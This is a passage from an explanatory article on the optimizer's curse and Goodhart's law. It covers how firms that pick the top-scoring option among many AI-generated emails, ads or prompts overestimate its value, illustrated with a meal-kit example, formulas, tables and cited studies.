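# The optimizer's curse when firms choose among many AI-generated options by measured performance

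## Choosing the best-scoring option, and why it disappoints

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the best-scoring option in a set to perform worse than its score suggests, even when every score is right on average before anyone chooses. It affects any firm that measures several options with some error and adopts the top scorer, whether the options are advertisements, prices, product features or trading strategies. The effect is much older than AI, but it matters more now because AI systems can generate hundreds of options, while testing them still takes time and requires customers.

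Suppose a meal-kit subscription company wants an email offer that will win back lapsed customers. It asks a language model for ten versions, sends each to a random 2,500 people on its list, and counts the clicks. From then on, it sends everyone the version with the highest click rate, which was 4.6% in the test. A month later, that version's click rate has settled at 4.0%, and the customers it brings in are cancelling sooner than the company had planned for.

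The company generates candidates (options it could adopt), scores each one, selects the one with the best score, and adopts it. Adoption usually also means writing the score into a forecast. The disappointment appears after adoption but starts in the scoring and selecting.

An email's *intended value* is what the company wants from it, the lifetime profit from the subscriptions it brings in. Nobody can observe that within a week, so the company compares candidates on a *metric*, the click rate. A candidate's *measured score* is its result on that metric in a finite test. This score can differ from the intended value in two ways. *Sampling noise* is the difference between the measured score and the result the same metric would give with unlimited data. *Metric error* is the difference between that unlimited-data result and the intended value, and sending the email to more people does not reduce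 it.

The two gaps add up once everything is on one scale. Suppose that a click has historically brought the company $5 of profit. The winner's 4.6% then amounts to a measured score of 23 cents per recipient, and its long-run rate of 4.0% to 20 cents. But this version leans on a steep discount for the first box, attracts people who leave after one delivery, and really earns 14 cents. So:

measured score (23) = intended value (14) + metric error (6) + sampling noise (3)

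The *overstatement*, the measured score of the chosen candidate minus its true value, is 9 cents. It would be 3 cents if true value meant click value alone, so the scale used for true value always matters. A bigger test would have reduced the 3 cents but not the other 6.

### How an A/B test produces a score

Online firms commonly score options with A/B tests, which are randomised experiments that show different versions, or arms, to different users and compare a metric between them. Because the test assigns users at random, the groups should be alike except for the version they see, so a difference in the metric comes from either the version or chance. *MetaStrategy* (2026) describes a typical two-arm test from July 2026, on a recommendation service with hundreds of millions of daily users. For seven days, the control group kept the existing ranking system, while the treatment group had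 the same system plus a small language model that generates ranking strategies. Each group had 1% of the traffic and included millions of people. The engineers had first run an A/A test, in which both groups get the same service, and found no material imbalance.

Clicks rose by 2.11% and the total value of transactions by 2.83%. Both increases were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce increases this large. The number of transactions fell by 0.24%, well within the range of chance. So even with millions of users per arm, a firm that cared about clicks would have read this test differently from one that cared about the number of purchases. The meal-kit company's test has the same design, with ten arms and far fewer people.

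### The curse itself

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler gave the optimizer's curse its name and its standard statement in a 2006 article in *Management Science*; Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints the central pages. A decision maker faces n alternatives with true values μ₁, …, μₙ. By "true" Smith and Winkler mean what an analysis would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. The decision maker has only estimates V₁, …, Vₙ, perhaps from a $50,000 consulting study where the full answer would cost millions. The estimates are unbiased: whatever the true values are, the average of Vᵢ over many repetitions of the study equals μᵢ. Anyone who settled on an alternative in advance and then estimated it would, on average, get no surprise. Now let i* be the alternative with the highest estimate. Then

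E[Vᵢ* − μᵢ*] ≥ 0

where E stands for the average over many repetitions. The inequality is strict whenever noise can change which alternative comes out on top, and in business it nearly always can.

Their first example has three alternatives, all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The largest of three such draws averages 0.85, so if you pick the alternative with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With three equally good options on any scale, the winner's score will be too high by an average of 85% of the standard deviation of the scores.

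With ten equally good options, the best measured result exceeds the true rate by 154% of the standard deviation on average, which is enough to account for the 4.6% in the meal-kit test. If all ten emails have a long-run click rate of 4.0% and each is sent to 2,500 people, the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 0.39 percentage points. The best of the ten will then show, on average, 4.0 + 1.54 × 0.39 = 4.6%, even though it is no better than the others.

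Even when every score is unbiased, the winning score tends to be too high. Each score is part merit and part luck, and "unbiased" means only that the good and bad luck cancel on average across all ten emails. But the company acts only on the highest score, and a score is more likely to be the highest when its luck was good. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal value. Each option's score is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. Three times in four, at least one score is too high, and the firm picks an overrated option. One time in four, both are too low, and the firm underestimates the option it picks. If the fixed amount is one point, the winner's score is on average 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points too high.

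The general proof, as Ben-Haim sets it out, takes only a few lines. Let b be the option that is truly best.

- The winner's score is at least as high as b's score, because the winner won.
- The winner's true value is at most b's true value, because b is best.
- So the winner's error (score minus true value) is at least as large as b's error, every time anyone runs the test.
- The identity of b does not depend on the luck of the test, so b's error averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more.

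Nothing in this argument requires a normal distribution, or equal noise, or independent scores. Those things affect only the size of the overstatement.

The winner's score overstates its true value by close to the largest amount when all the options are equally good. When one option is far better than the rest, noise has little effect on which one wins. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values, but a mistake made the overstatement appear to shrink quickly as the gaps widened. In their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007), when the true values are one standard deviation of noise apart, the firm picks the best option 73% of the time, and the winner's score is still too high by 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 in the original article. When they are two standard deviations apart, the firm picks the best option 92% of the time and the overstatement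 is 0.21. A firm can therefore choose correctly in most of its tests and still overestimate how well the chosen options will perform.

The winner disappoints less when all the candidates share the same errors, because a shared error doesn't affect which one wins. For example, a public holiday that lifts every email's click rate by the same amount cannot help one email beat another. In the two-option example, if both scores are always too high together or too low together, the winner's score is right on average.

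When all the scores are equally noisy and the firm knows nothing else about the candidates, the top scorer is still its best bet. When some scores are much noisier than others, the top scorer may be only the candidate with the smallest sample. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, argues that the choice itself may be sound, but the naive forecast of its results is too optimistic. This inflated estimate causes harm when the firm bases a decision on it. Suppose the meal-kit company already has an email with a 4.0% click rate, and replacing it pays only if the new one gains half a percentage point. If the company tests ten new versions that are no better than the old one, the winner will on average appear to gain 0.6 points, and the company will pay for a switch that brings no improvement.

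### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea came from the oil business. In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, engineers at Atlantic Richfield (Arco), named the "winner's curse" in an article on bidding for drilling rights. *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, recounts that Arco had won everything it bid on at one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and wanted to avoid a repeat. The engineers argued that the highest bidder for a tract tends to be the company that has overvalued it. A company's estimates could be correct on average over all the tracts it bid on and still be too high for the ones it won. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later paper, examined this hypothesis with a mathematical model and found that it held well beyond the case the engineers had described.

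Thaler (1988) brought the argument to economists with a classroom version in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins to the students. The winning bid will exceed the value of the coins.

In an auction, many companies estimate the value of one object, and the highest estimate wins. In the meal-kit test, one company estimates the value of many options and keeps the one with the highest estimate, so its own selection produces the curse without any rival bidders. In both cases, the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, and people who run A/B tests often use the auction term "winner's curse" for their own problem.

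In 1984 J. Richard Harrison and James March described the firm's side of it and defined "postdecision surprise" as the realised value of a decision minus the estimate that led to it. A positive surprise is elation and a negative one disappointment. Overstatement is the same gap with the sign reversed, once luck in the outcome has averaged out. Smith and Winkler adopted the term, proved that the average surprise is negative for anyone who always picks the highest estimate, and proposed a statistical correction. According to the Columbia post, its author and two colleagues independently reached much the same result in 2007 for a long series of two-way choices rather than one choice among many. That version fits a firm that runs hundreds of small A/B tests a year, keeps the better arm each time and adds up the gains.

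### Four ways for a metric to fail

Goodhart's law covers a wider set of troubles. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people lean on it for purposes of control, and later writers have stretched the phrase over almost any failure of a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

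- **Regressional:** selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error.
- **Extremal:** hard selection reaches candidates so unusual that the old link between metric and goal no longer holds, as with an email that gets record clicks because it looks like an unpaid bill.
- **Causal:** the firm raises the metric by a route that bypasses the goal, for instance by enlarging the button so that people hit it by accident.
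- **Adversarial:** someone else with other aims exploits the metric, as an agency on a per-click fee might.

The optimizer's curse is the regressional form. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as M = G + noise, where M is the metric and G is the goal. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G, and probably also a lot of noise raising its score. They regard this form as the most basic of the four and say that "it cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. It is also the mildest, because in their simple model a higher score still indicates a better candidate, though by a smaller margin than the scores suggest. The winner merely falls short of its score, whereas under the causal form, they note, selecting harder can be counterproductive. The forms often occur together, so a firm whose winner falls short cannot tell from the shortfall alone which form is responsible.

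### What cheap generation changes

Firms used to have few options to choose from because people had to think them up. A copywriter might offer three emails, whereas a language model can supply a thousand for very little money. Finding out which one customers respond to has not become easier to the same degree. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta, describe this problem in the company's advertising in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*. They write that cheap generation "has only shifted the bottleneck from generation to evaluation". Each extra advertisement in a live test uses up traffic, delays the decision and may show users a worse advertisement than they would otherwise have seen.

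Scientists report something similar. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but they also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial demand for ways to verify what AI produces. These are researchers' impressions of their own work, and laboratories differ from marketing departments, but the findings are consistent with what the Meta team describes. Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the kinds of task AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery.

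Faster models do not by themselves make checking fast. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), on AI in research, points out that reproducing a result or running an experiment takes time even when the AI's contribution turns out to be sound, and that a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. Similarly, an email offer is quick to read, but its effect on cancellations takes months to appear.

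A firm with a thousand drafts and enough traffic to test ten can leave the other 990 untested. To score more of them, it has to accept less accurate scores. It can divide the same traffic among more drafts. Sending a hundred emails to 25,000 recipients instead of ten, for example, would cut the readers per email from 2,500 to 250 and raise the standard deviation of each click rate from 0.39 to 1.24 percentage points. Or it can do most of the scoring with a substitute for customers, such as a model that predicts engagement from past tests. Lee and colleagues built such a model and used it to decide which advertisements to test, but not which to adopt. In their main field experiment, the advertisement the model scored highest finished 43rd out of 50.

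## How the overstatement grows with the number of candidates

The ten emails in the meal-kit example all had the same long-run click rate, so the winner's lead was pure luck. Real drafts differ in merit, so a high score partly reflects merit. A simple model of merit and luck gives the overstatement for any number of candidates and shows whether a firm with a thousand drafts gains anything by scoring them all.

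### The normal model

This calculation ignores metric error by defining a candidate's true value as its score on the metric with unlimited data. Suppose the true click rates of the emails a language model might write follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². Each test adds sampling noise with mean zero and variance e². Because the noise is independent of the true click rate, the measured click rates have variance s² + e².

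Let k(N) be the average value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean zero and standard deviation one. For three draws it is 0.85 and for ten it is 1.54, the same figures as in the examples with equally good options. Since the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), the best of N scores averages

winner's score = m + k(N) × √(s² + e²)

How much of that lead is real depends on the shrinkage factor, h = s²/(s² + e²), the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. An email with a score of y has an expected true value of m + h(y − m). If h is one half, an email that scores a point above average is, on average, really half a point better. This holds for the top scorer too, because once its own score is known, the other emails' scores reveal nothing more about its luck. Therefore

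winner's true value = m + h × k(N) × √(s² + e²)

overstatement = (1 − h) × k(N) × √(s² + e²)

If all the candidates are equally good, s and h are both zero and the overstatement is k(N) × e. If the test is large enough to eliminate noise, h is one and the whole lead survives.

Animal breeders have long used the same arithmetic. When they breed from the heaviest males and females in a herd, the offspring keep, on average, only the heritable share of the parents' average extra weight. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies this "breeder's equation" to AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring version. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) derives the same overstatement for choosing one item from many using a single evaluator's scores.

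### How fast k(N) grows

The exact value of k(N) comes from an integral:

k(N) = N × ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw falls below z. The integral weights each value z by the chance that one draw lands there and the other N − 1 land below it. A simpler way to find k(N) is to use published tables of the normal range, which is the gap between the highest and lowest draw. By symmetry, the average range is twice k(N). *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an average range of 5.015 for a hundred draws, so k(100) is about 2.51.

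k(1,000) is 3.24 and k(10,000) is 3.85. k always grows with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.97, going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.61. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* provides an approximation for samples of up to 100 million, which gives about 4.9 for a million draws.

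Many texts approximate k(N) as √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper on random walks, gives this expression as an upper limit, together with a correction that shrinks only slowly. At N = 1,000, the rough formula gives 3.72, which is 15% too high. As Hu and Tang point out, it is useless with four candidates, where it gives 1.67 and the true figure is 1.03.

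### When every candidate gets an equally large test

Suppose the meal-kit company can send every draft to 2,500 people, however many drafts it has. The noise in each measured click rate then has a standard deviation of 0.39 percentage points. Suppose also that the drafts' true click rates have the same standard deviation, around an average of 4.0%. If one unit is 0.39 points, s and e are both 1, and h is 0.5. The table shows the winner's results in these units, measured from the average draft.

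| Candidates (N) | k(N) | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Testing a thousand drafts instead of ten more than doubles the overstatement, but it also more than doubles the winner's real advantage. The winner among ten drafts has a measured click rate of 4.9% and a true rate of 4.4%. The winner among a thousand has a measured rate of 5.8% and a true rate of 4.9%. A company that tests a thousand drafts therefore gets a better email, even though it is more disappointed by the result, but the test requires 2.5 million recipients.

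Disappointment also becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. When h is one half, the chance that the winner is at least as good as its score is exactly 1/(N + 1). That is one in eleven with ten candidates and about one in a thousand with a thousand. A firm used to an occasional pleasant surprise from small tests is unlikely to get one from a very broad test.

The model's assumption that true values follow a normal distribution matters little for small sets of candidates. Smith and Winkler's corrected figure for three options with fixed true values is 0.54, close to the 0.60 in the table. Hu and Tang tested the formula on AI-generated candidates. They had Qwen language models write four new versions of their own instructions at a time, for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems, and scored every version on 600 items. They then repeatedly split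 those items into a small set for choosing the winner and used the rest to judge it.

When the winner was chosen on only 16 items, its real lead over the average version was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. The normal model predicted that share with an average error of 6 percentage points across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items. The error fell to 3 points when Hu and Tang replaced the normal curve with the actual distribution of true effects. They took the variances from the same data, so they tested the model's form but not its ability to forecast. The normal version overestimated the share where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad. Such failures widen the spread of true values and so raise h, but they don't help a firm identify the best of the good candidates.

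### When the candidates share a fixed amount of traffic

Few firms can test each of a thousand candidates on as many people as they would if they had only ten. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (2026) describes dividing limited user traffic among many simultaneous tests as a significant challenge even for large online platforms. Suppose the meal-kit company has a total of 250,000 recipients and splits them equally among its drafts. The noise variance, e², is then proportional to the number of drafts, N. In the same units as before, s is still 1, but e² is 0.01 × N.

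| Candidates (N) | Recipients per draft | h | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25,000 | 0.91 | 1.61 | 1.47 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.67 | 2.75 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0.50 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.09 | 10.75 | 0.98 | 9.77 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.01 | 38.7 | 0.38 | 38.3 |

The winner's true value peaks at around 50 drafts and then falls, while its score keeps rising. Spreading the recipients over a thousand drafts yields a slightly worse email than testing only four, and spreading them over ten thousand yields a worse one than testing two. A manager who compared only the winning scores would conclude that the broadest search had worked best by far.

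So if a firm can test more candidates just as precisely, its forecast will be too high, but it will still adopt a better candidate than a narrower search would have found. If testing more candidates makes each test less precise, the firm can end up with a worse one. Even with 10,000 drafts and 25 recipients each, the top scorer is still the company's best choice once the results are in, but the company should have designed the test with fewer drafts. If it had picked 50 at random and tested only those, its winner would have had nearly five times the real advantage.

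The normal curve describes the last row poorly. With 25 recipients, an email with a 4% click rate gets one click on average, but the best of 10,000 such emails would usually get six or seven. Its apparent click rate would be 24% or 28%, further from the true 4% than the 19% estimated from the normal curve.

The best number of candidates depends on how much traffic there is. With 2.5 million recipients instead of 250,000, it rises from about 50 drafts to about 300, and the winner's true value at that number rises from 1.84 to 2.52. A company that had been testing 100 drafts could use the extra recipients to test 1,000 drafts at the old sample size, which would give a true value of 2.29. Testing the same 100 drafts on ten times as many people each would give a higher value, 2.39.

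The Stanford and Netflix study *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall when a firm splits its users equally and can launch only one idea. Its explanation is similar: a firm that tests too little misses very good ideas, and one that tests too much runs into the winner's curse. Its approximation for the winner's true value is the model above with √(2 ln N) in place of k(N), once a missing factor of s² is restored.

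*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports a simulation matched to past tests on Optimizely, a commercial A/B testing platform. The simulation split 5,700 users among two to ten arms. The overstatement grew with the number of arms, even though 82% of the arms had no true effect and the effects of the rest varied widely.

Berman and colleagues also measure regret, the gap between the best candidate's true value and the chosen one's. With shared traffic, regret in the meal-kit example is 0.07 for ten drafts and 2.26 for a thousand. The best of the thousand emails is worth 3.24 on average, but the test cannot identify it. Regret alone does not show that searching more broadly did harm, because it also rises when every draft gets a full-sized test, from 0.45 to 0.95. In that case, the best available email improves faster than the chosen one. To judge whether a broader search helped,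 a firm has to compare the true values of the winners.

### Launching one idea or many

A firm can send only one version of an email to everyone, but it can launch many unrelated improvements to a website. Suppose candidates are on average as good as the current version, their gains add up, and the firm adopts every candidate that scores above the current version. With the same fixed traffic, the expected total gain rises from 3.8 units for ten candidates to 28 for a hundred, 120 for a thousand and 397 for ten thousand. Each test becomes less reliable as candidates are added, but the firm no longer relies only on the candidate with the luckiest score.

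Sudijono and colleagues recommend much more testing in this setting. Using estimates from a Netflix programme and a pool of 250 million users, they calculate that the firm should run several orders of magnitude more tests than it does, each with far fewer users than the several million it uses now. The calculation assumes that tests are free and that extra ideas are as good as the existing ones. When they added a fixed cost per test, the best number of tests was still at least several times the current number. If the average idea is worse than the current version, the total gain eventually stops rising as more ideas are tested. Advice to "test more ideas" may therefore be wrong for a team that must choose a single winner, even if it is right for one that ships every improvement.

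The best strategy also depends on how common extreme successes are, as Azevedo and colleagues showed in 2020. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) summarises their result as advice to run many small tests when idea quality has fat tails, meaning that a few ideas are vastly better than the rest. Even a crude test can pick out a huge success, and a firm that leaves one untested misses a large gain. Fat tails in the measurement errors have the opposite effect, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from a large error.

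For firms that pay for each measurement instead of sharing out a fixed pool, *Sampling with Costs* (2015) shows that if merit and noise are both normal and sampling is profitable at all, it pays to sample at least three items. Two candidates give an expected gain of k(2) = 0.56, or 0.28 per measurement, and the third adds another 0.28. Noise scales all these gains down by the same factor, so it can make sampling unprofitable but cannot make sampling two items better than sampling three.

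### Near-duplicates and the effective number of candidates

The model assumes that candidates are independent, but if a firm asks a language model for a thousand emails, many will make the same offer in different words. Suppose the true values of any two drafts have a correlation of ρ. Part of each draft's value is then common to all of them, and only the rest, with variance (1 − ρ)s², differs between drafts. The best draft exceeds the average by k(N) × s × √(1 − ρ).

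The *effective N* is the number of independent candidates that would give the same expected best as the correlated ones. A thousand drafts have an effective N of about 56 when their correlation is 0.5, and four when it is 0.9. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* uses a general theorem that gives a similar result for less regular patterns of similarity. If the average squared difference between normal variables does not increase for any pair, their expected maximum cannot rise.

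Near-duplicates do not necessarily reduce the overstatement. If the company sends each of the thousand drafts to its own 2,500 recipients, luck still affects each draft's score independently, however similar the texts are. When the drafts' true values have a correlation of 0.9, the winner's score is 3.40 units above average, but its true value is only 0.31 above average, an overstatement of 3.09. With independent drafts, the winner's true value and the overstatement were both 2.29. The overstatement grows because the drafts' true values vary less, while luck still varies their scores by the same amount.

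An automated scorer may instead make similar errors on similar texts. If those errors also have a correlation of 0.9, the result is the same as for four independent candidates, with a true value of about 0.7 and an overstatement of about 0.7. The broad search then produces a smaller overstatement but still gains little. In a live test, the company would do better to merge near-identical drafts beforehand and test each remaining draft on more recipients.

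Hu and Tang tested every new version on the same items and against the same existing instruction, so the versions shared some of their errors. Only 44% to 60% of the error variance in the measured gains came from errors that differed between versions, which is the part that belongs in e². The rest came from shared errors, which raised or lowered all the measured gains together.

Asking for more varied candidates has the opposite effect to adding duplicates. With noise held at 1, doubling s, the spread in the candidates' true quality, from 1 to 2 multiplies the winner's real advantage by about 2.5 and cuts its overstatement by more than a third. Sudijono and colleagues recommend that firms seek more diverse ideas if they find it hard to raise the average quality. For the meal-kit company, ten different offers are likely to be more useful than a hundred rewordings of one.

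### Who reaches the top when some scores are noisier

So far every candidate in a test has had the same sample size. In practice, one email may have fewer recipients because it goes out on a quiet day or is added to the test late. Candidates with fewer recipients have noisier scores, so they are over-represented at both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

Arbuzov calculated how often each of ten bidders wins an auction when all of them estimate the same value, with errors whose standard deviations run from 0.2 to 1.1. The noisiest bidder wins 20.5% of the time and the most precise only 0.85%. The winner overestimates by 1.41 on average when it is the noisiest bidder, and by 0.30 when it is the most precise. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if all nine rivals underestimate, which happens in one of 512 auctions on average. The same arithmetic applies when a firm compares ten equally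 good emails sent to different numbers of recipients.

Arbuzov takes a real example from earlier research on schools. Of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania, six were among the state's smallest 3%, four times their proportionate share. A small school's average depends on few pupils, so a handful of strong pupils can put the school among the top scorers.

Unequal precision can also make the top scorer the wrong choice. Suppose one email gets a 4.5% click rate from 25,000 recipients and another gets 6.0% from 250. With true rates varying by 0.39 points around 4.0%, h is 0.91 for the larger test and 0.09 for the smaller. The expected true rates are therefore 4.0 + 0.91 × 0.5 = 4.45% and 4.0 + 0.09 × 2.0 = 4.18%, so the company should choose the first email even though its score is 1.5 points lower. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving the prompts given to AI systems, also uses a separate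 shrinkage factor for each candidate, which preserves almost all of the observed gain when the measurement is precise and almost none when it is very noisy.

Some testing methods deliberately make samples unequal by moving traffic towards promising candidates during the test. This can find a good candidate with fewer recipients than an equal split would need.

### Extra candidates that are worse than the current version

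The tables compare the winner with the average candidate, but a firm cares whether the winner beats the current version. A product refined for years is hard to improve, and random changes tend to make it worse. Sudijono and colleagues treat an average effect of zero or below as realistic for mature testing programmes.

AI rewrites can be much worse than that. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the one they were meant to replace, and new versions lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the setting. Using stronger models to write the new versions made little difference to these figures.

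A large set of bad candidates can produce an apparent improvement. Suppose every candidate is worse than the current version by one standard deviation of noise, and the firm knows the current version's performance exactly. A single candidate will then appear better 16% of the time. With ten candidates, at least one will appear better 82% of the time, and with a hundred this is practically certain. Hu and Tang calculate that the single candidate's score, though right on average over all tests, is too high by 1.53 standard deviations of noise when it beats the current version. The firm then measures a gain of about half a standard deviation, although switching lowers performance by one standard deviation. A firm can guard against this by requiring a larger measured gain before it switches, and the required gain should rise as the average candidate gets worse.

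A larger set of drafts with a lower average true rate can still be worth testing if the average is not too much lower. With 2,500 recipients per draft, the winner among a thousand exceeds its set's average true rate by 1.2 units more than the winner among ten does, or 0.47 percentage points of click rate. Suppose a copywriter's ten emails have an average true rate of 4.0% and a language model's thousand average 3.4%, with the same spread around each average. This gap of 0.6 points is more than 0.47, so the model's winner will have a lower true rate than the copywriter's (4.3% against 4.4%), even though it will score higher in the test (5.2% against 4.9%).

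## Sampling noise and metric error

The calculations so far have used an email's long-run click rate as its true value. If the true value is profit instead, metric error limits how much the meal-kit company can gain from larger tests.

### How the winner's lead divides

Suppose that an email's measured score is the sum of its intended value, its metric error and its sampling noise, all on one scale. Suppose also that the three vary independently from draft to draft, with normal distributions and variances g², x² and e². The best of N scores then exceeds the average by

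winner's lead = k(N) × √(g² + x² + e²)

where k(N) is, as before, the average of the largest of N standard normal draws. Each part contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance. If metric error accounts for half the variance in scores, it accounts on average for half of the winner's lead.

In the earlier example, with 2,500 recipients per draft, sampling noise had the same variance as the drafts' long-run click rates. Now suppose that only a quarter of the variance in long-run click rates reflects differences in profit, and the rest is metric error. The table shows the best of 100 drafts relative to the average draft, in the same units as before (one unit is worth about 2 cents per recipient). Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

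| Recipients per draft | Winner's score | Intended value | Metric error | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 3.55 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 1.77 |
| 25,000 | 2.63 | 0.60 | 1.79 | 0.24 |
| 250,000 | 2.52 | 0.62 | 1.87 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 2.51 | 0.63 | 1.88 | 0 |

A test a hundred times as large removes almost all the noise and reduces the overstatement from 3.1 to 1.9 units. But the metric error in the winner's score grows from 1.33 to 1.87. Although the metric error of any given draft does not change, the company can now identify the most-clicked email more reliably, and the most-clicked emails tend to be those whose clicks exaggerate their profit.

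The winner's intended value improves too, but no test of these drafts on clicks can raise it above 0.63. In general, with unlimited data,

winner's intended value = r × k(N) standard deviations

Here r is the correlation across candidates between intended value and the metric with unlimited data, and the standard deviation is of intended value. In the example, r is 0.5 (the square root of one quarter) and the standard deviation is half a unit. With a finite test, the winner's intended value is r × √h × k(N), where h is the metric's shrinkage factor. More data can raise h to at most one but doesn't change r. With 2,500 recipients per draft, h was 0.5, so the company was already getting 71% of the maximum.

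### A better metric or more candidates

The table shows the winner's intended value with unlimited data, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Candidates (N) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 1.93 | 3.08 |

When a metric has a correlation of 0.2 with profit, the top scorer among 10,000 candidates is expected to be 0.77 standard deviations above average in profit, the same as the top scorer among ten when the correlation is 0.5. A company that ranks 10,000 emails by clicks may therefore do no better than one that ranks ten by how many customers are still subscribed after two months, if retention predicts profit that much better. The winner among 10,000 would still have the more impressive score, at 3.85 standard deviations above average on its metric compared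 with 1.54 for the winner among ten.

A firm gains more from improving its metric when it has more candidates to choose from. With 1,000 candidates, raising r from 0.2 to 0.3 has the same effect as increasing the number of candidates to a million.

Drug companies have faced this choice on a much larger scale. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of testing compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted R&D cost per new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

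Their explanation uses a model in which a laboratory or animal test scores each compound and only those above a threshold go further. They use "predictive validity" to mean the correlation, in large samples, between the test's scores and a later, more definitive result, such as success in patients. This correlation is r in the formula. They distinguish it from reliability, the consistency of repeated measurements, which larger samples can improve. They find that when good drugs are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of compounds screened. When the correlation is very low, screening more compounds barely changes the share of selected compounds that are good.

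Scannell and Bosley also simulated several screens in a row. They set each threshold so that a tenth of the starting compounds would exceed it, and counted the best tenth as good. A single screen with a correlation of 0.9 processed 14 compounds for each good one it found. Two screens with correlations of 0.7 processed 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 processed 70, yet a smaller share of the compounds that passed were good than with the single screen. Four screens processed 22 compounds for each good one at a correlation of 0.9 and about 739 at 0.3. Of the compounds that passed all four, 9% were bad at a correlation of 0.9 and 52% at 0.3.

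These figures come from a simulation, so they show only how much validity could matter. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that average validity has fallen because the best disease models led to effective treatments, which left researchers working on diseases with worse models. They concede that estimates of validity are educated guesses at best. They also think managers favour throughput partly because it is easier to measure and report than validity. Similarly, the meal-kit company always knows how many emails it has tested, but to estimate r it needs to know the eventual profit from many past emails.

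### When harder selection stops paying

In the normal model, if r is positive and every candidate gets an equally large test, each extra candidate adds less than the one before, and eventually the gain no longer covers the cost of scoring. Suppose one standard deviation of intended value is worth $100,000 and each extra candidate costs $2 to score. At r = 0.2, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 costs $1,800 and gains $14,700, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 costs $18,000 and gains only $12,200. At r = 0.8, that second increase would gain $48,800, well above its cost. A firm with a poor metric should therefore stop sooner than one with a good metric. If r is negative, adding candidates lowers the expected intended value of the chosen option from the start.

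A firm may also give up on a metric too early. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, prove that when value and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between metric and value approaches zero as the pool is narrowed to higher-scoring candidates, even though their average value keeps rising. (If value and error are correlated, the proof also requires value to vary more than error.) If the correlation is 0.5 across all candidates, it is only 0.18 among the 1% that score highest on the metric. A company that compared clicks with profit only among its finalists might wrongly conclude that clicks were useless for choosing finalists.

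### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under the normal curve, but some real metrics produce them, for example when a fault in the tracking code counts each click a thousand times. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about such cases. In their model, a candidate's score is its value plus its error. They accept only candidates who score above a threshold, and let that threshold rise without limit. A firm that chooses the best of more and more candidates gets much the same effect as raising the threshold. Both results assume that value and error are independent.

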